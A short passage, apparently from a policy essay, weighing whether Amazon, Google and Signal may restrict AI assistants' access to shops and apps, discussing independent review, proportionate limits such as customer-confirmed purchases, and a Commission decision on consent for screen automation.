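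Outside review works only if the reviewer doesn't depend on the company. Amazon's security claims looked weak after review by judges it hadn't chosen. On Android, a rejected developer would appeal to a body that Google appointed.

It also matters whether the restriction is broader than the risk. If Amazon's concern is wrong orders, it could let assistants search the store and fill a basket but have the customer confirm the purchase, so banning them from the whole store needs some further reason.

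Signal's president wants apps to have a switch that puts them off-limits to assistants. The proposal is a useful comparison because Signal has no advertising to protect. But if every app had such a switch, a shop could use it to keep out competitors. The Commission's decision partly addresses this by letting apps choose which stored data and built-in functions to share. For screen automation, its summary mentions only the user's consent, and the people who sent the user private messages have no say. One compromise would be to let any app hide private conversations from assistants, but require a shop to justify blocking a purchase that the customer could make by hand.
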